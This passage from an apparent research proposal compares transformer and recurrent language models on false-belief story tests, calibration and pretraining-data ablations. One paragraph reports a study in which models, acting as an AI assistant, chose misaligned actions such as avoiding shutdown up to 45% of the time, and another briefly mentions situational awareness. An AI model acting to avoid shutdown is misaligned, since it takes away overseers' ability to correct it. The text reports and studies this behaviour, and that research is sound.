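As in the 2018 study of small networks, the tester should also check whether the model followed the story. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* has suitable control questions. Each passage gets four new endings, which test recall of where the object was at the start and at the end, who first put it away and who moved it. Another set of passages tests whether the model can predict where the second character, who moved the object and always knows where it is, will look for it.

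Olmo 2 13B did surprisingly badly on some of these. It reported the object's two locations fairly well and could name the character who moved it, but it tended to give the same name when asked who had first put the object away. When the question used the word "thinks", it also favoured the old location for the character who had just moved the object. A tester who saw only its answers about the first character might have credited it with a more coherent understanding of the story than it had.

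A tester could make the task harder for the recurrent layers by placing filler text between Anna's move and the question about Sean, as Li and Merrill did in their own tests. They also suggest tests in which new people and objects keep appearing and their relations keep changing. Adding what each person has seen would make this a theory-of-mind test.

### How large must the models be?

Small models cannot do the task, whatever their architecture. *Developmental Trajectories* tested seven transformers on the 192 passages at successive pretraining checkpoints.

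| Model | Pretraining tokens | Overall accuracy during pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 14M, 1B, 6.9B and 12B | 299 billion | stayed around chance |
| Olmo 2 1B | 4 trillion | stayed around chance |
| Olmo 2 7B | 3.9 trillion | rose late in training |
| Olmo 2 13B | 5 trillion | rose late in training |

Model size and amount of training both mattered. Pythia 12B was large enough but had too little training, and Olmo 2 1B was too small despite plenty of training. The required size for this kind of model is therefore between 1 and 7 billion parameters.

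Kouwenhoven and colleagues estimate that Olmo 2 7B needed at least 300 billion tokens of training, counting only the false-belief half of the passages. Elsewhere in the paper they give 12.5% of the training data, which would be nearly 500 billion tokens. The model learned grammar much earlier, passing 80% on a broad grammar test within 25 billion tokens. Training for the Pythia models ended at about the point where Olmo 2 7B began to do better than chance.

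The small Parc models would almost certainly all score at chance, so comparing them would not show whether architecture affects the scores. The largest is about a fortieth the size of Olmo 2 7B, and all of them were trained on less than 1% of the text that model needed. The matched transformer, hybrid and pure recurrent models that Li and Merrill compared have 1 billion parameters each, so they are probably too small as well.

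Two public models without attention, Falcon Mamba 7B and xLSTM 7B, are past both thresholds, going by the token counts that Merrill and colleagues list. Neither has a matched transformer, but a pass by either one could be evidence against the attention hypothesis, unlike a pass by Olmo Hybrid. The first experiment should include both models, since they would take as little compute to run as the Olmo pair.

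### Calibration on the same questions

The self-knowledge part of the experiment needs its own questions, because 192 passages are too few to measure calibration. Splitting them into ten bins leaves about 19 per bin, so even a perfectly calibrated model that was right 70% of the time would show a calibration error of around 8 points by chance. With 5,000 questions, that error would be under 2 points.

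The tester could give both base models the same 5,000 factual questions and compare the probabilities of four full-text answers to each. This format avoids the trouble that some recurrent models have with lettered options. The model's choice is the most probable answer, and its confidence is that answer's share of the four answers' total probability. The tester would report accuracy, calibration error and AUROC separately for each model.

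The most useful questions are the ones only one of the models answers correctly. Suppose there are 750 of these, and each model gets half of them right. If the hybrid's confidence reflects only how hard a question is for models in general, it should be about the same on both halves. If its confidence is higher on the questions that it alone gets right, that confidence also reflects what the hybrid itself knows. This test adapts Kadavath and colleagues' comparison of two transformers by varying the architecture instead of the training text.

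Researchers should ask only post-trained models questions about what they are. To find out where the answers come from, researchers would have to change the training text.

### Crossing two architectures with two bodies of text

The Olmo experiment varies the architecture and keeps the text nearly fixed, so it cannot show which text the ability depends on. To find out, researchers could train a transformer and a pure recurrent model on ordinary text, then train another of each with some of that text removed. They would remove talk about mental states to test theory of mind, and talk about AI systems to test situational awareness.

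Researchers have already used this design to study grammar. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) trained transformers and LSTMs, an older type of recurrent network, on text without sentences containing a particular construction, then tested whether the models could still handle that construction. The transformers predicted text better overall, but the LSTMs generalized equally well to the missing constructions. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) also trained both kinds of model on filtered text and found no consistent effect of removing direct evidence. In one case, contractions such as "wanna", some filters seemed to help the transformers while the LSTMs got worse.

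Half of this experiment has already been done for talk about AI. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without such talk. To filter it out, they replaced the 9.3% of pretraining documents flagged by a list of blocked terms with repeats of other documents. They asked the models to choose between two actions as an AI assistant, one of them misaligned, such as avoiding shutdown. The model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, and the model trained on filtered text chose it 31% of the time. On a second set of questions, the figures were 40% and 22%.

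So text about AI affects how a model predicts that an AI will behave, at least in the architecture Tice and colleagues used. This result does not measure situational awareness, but they have released their models, so others could ask the models what they are or whether a prompt looks like a test. Completing the design would mean training two recurrent models on the same two bodies of text. Each of the original runs took 20,000 hours of H100 processor time, so at the same rate the two new runs would take about 40,000 hours.

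Searches found no study that removed talk about mental states from the training text. Hu and colleagues propose testing which kinds of pretraining text improve theory of mind, and Kouwenhoven and colleagues call for training on text without stories in the standard false-belief format. Removing only those stories would be fairly easy and would show whether models had learned the format, but the models would still learn from every other story in which someone is mistaken.

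Removing all talk about minds would be much harder. Words such as "think" and "know" are so common that deleting every document containing them would remove most fiction and conversation, and the model might then fail because it had read so few stories. Deleting only the sentences with those words would leave gaps in the stories. Researchers would need a control model trained on text from which they had deleted the same amount of similar material at random. They would also have to word the test questions with "goes to get" instead of "thinks", because a model that had never read "thinks" could fail by not knowing the word.

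Even then, a sentence such as "She looked in the drawer, but he had taken the key" would remain, and it implies a false belief without naming one. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* acknowledges the same problem with grammar, where the remaining sentences may still contain important cues.

With a sound control, the possible results would have these meanings.

| Models trained on ordinary text | Models trained on filtered text | Most likely meaning |
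|---|---|---|
| both pass | both fail | either architecture can learn the ability, but it needs talk about minds |
| both pass | both pass | neither attention nor explicit talk about minds is necessary |
| only the transformer passes | only the transformer passes | the ability is harder to learn without attention |
| both pass | only the transformer passes | the recurrent model needs more direct evidence in its text |
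| both fail | both fail | the models are too small or had too little training |

The fourth pattern is the hardest to establish because it depends on a difference between two differences. With four independent scores near 70% on the 192 passages, the effect would have to be about 19 points for the test to have 80% power to detect it. This estimate doesn't account for the grouping of passages into stories.

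The last pattern is a risk because models of the size that Tice and colleagues trained, with 550 billion training tokens, would be only slightly past the point where Olmo 2 7B began to beat chance. Training on 4 trillion tokens would be safer, but it would take about 145,000 processor hours per model if training time grows in proportion to tokens.

A cheaper experiment would add text instead of removing it. Tice and colleagues found that adding examples of well-behaved AI in only the last 10% of training gave most of the benefit of adding them throughout. Researchers could continue training both Olmo models from the end of pretraining, with and without extra stories about people who hold false beliefs. This would show whether the two architectures learn equally well from such stories, but not whether they need them.

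### Learning without human text

All of these models, including those trained on filtered text, would learn from human writing. Testing the most general hypothesis, that any sufficiently capable system learns to track beliefs, requires evidence from systems that are not trained on human writing.

*Developmental Trajectories* cites a 2016 study by Krupenye and colleagues, who reported that great apes anticipate that others will act on false beliefs. Kouwenhoven and colleagues write that researchers disagree about infants. Some argue that children under two can pass once the test doesn't rely on complex language, and others argue that only tests using language can show that a child understands false beliefs. But apes and infants come from species that evolved in social groups, so their success would not show that capability alone is enough.

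An artificial system could learn to predict what happens next in a simulated building where agents store objects, leave rooms and come back. The tester would then move an object while one agent was away. Training should exclude cases where an agent returns to find its object moved, or the system could learn the answer directly, as EntNet did from its false-belief stories.

A pass would be informative because the two remaining hypotheses predict different results. Suppose the chance of a pass is 0.8 if any capable system acquires the ability and 0.1 if the ability needs human text. A pass would then multiply the odds in favour of the general hypothesis by 8. A failure would multiply the odds in favour of the text hypothesis by 4.5, but only if the system was capable enough for the test to be fair. The tester could check this by asking the system to predict where an agent will look when nobody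 has moved the object.
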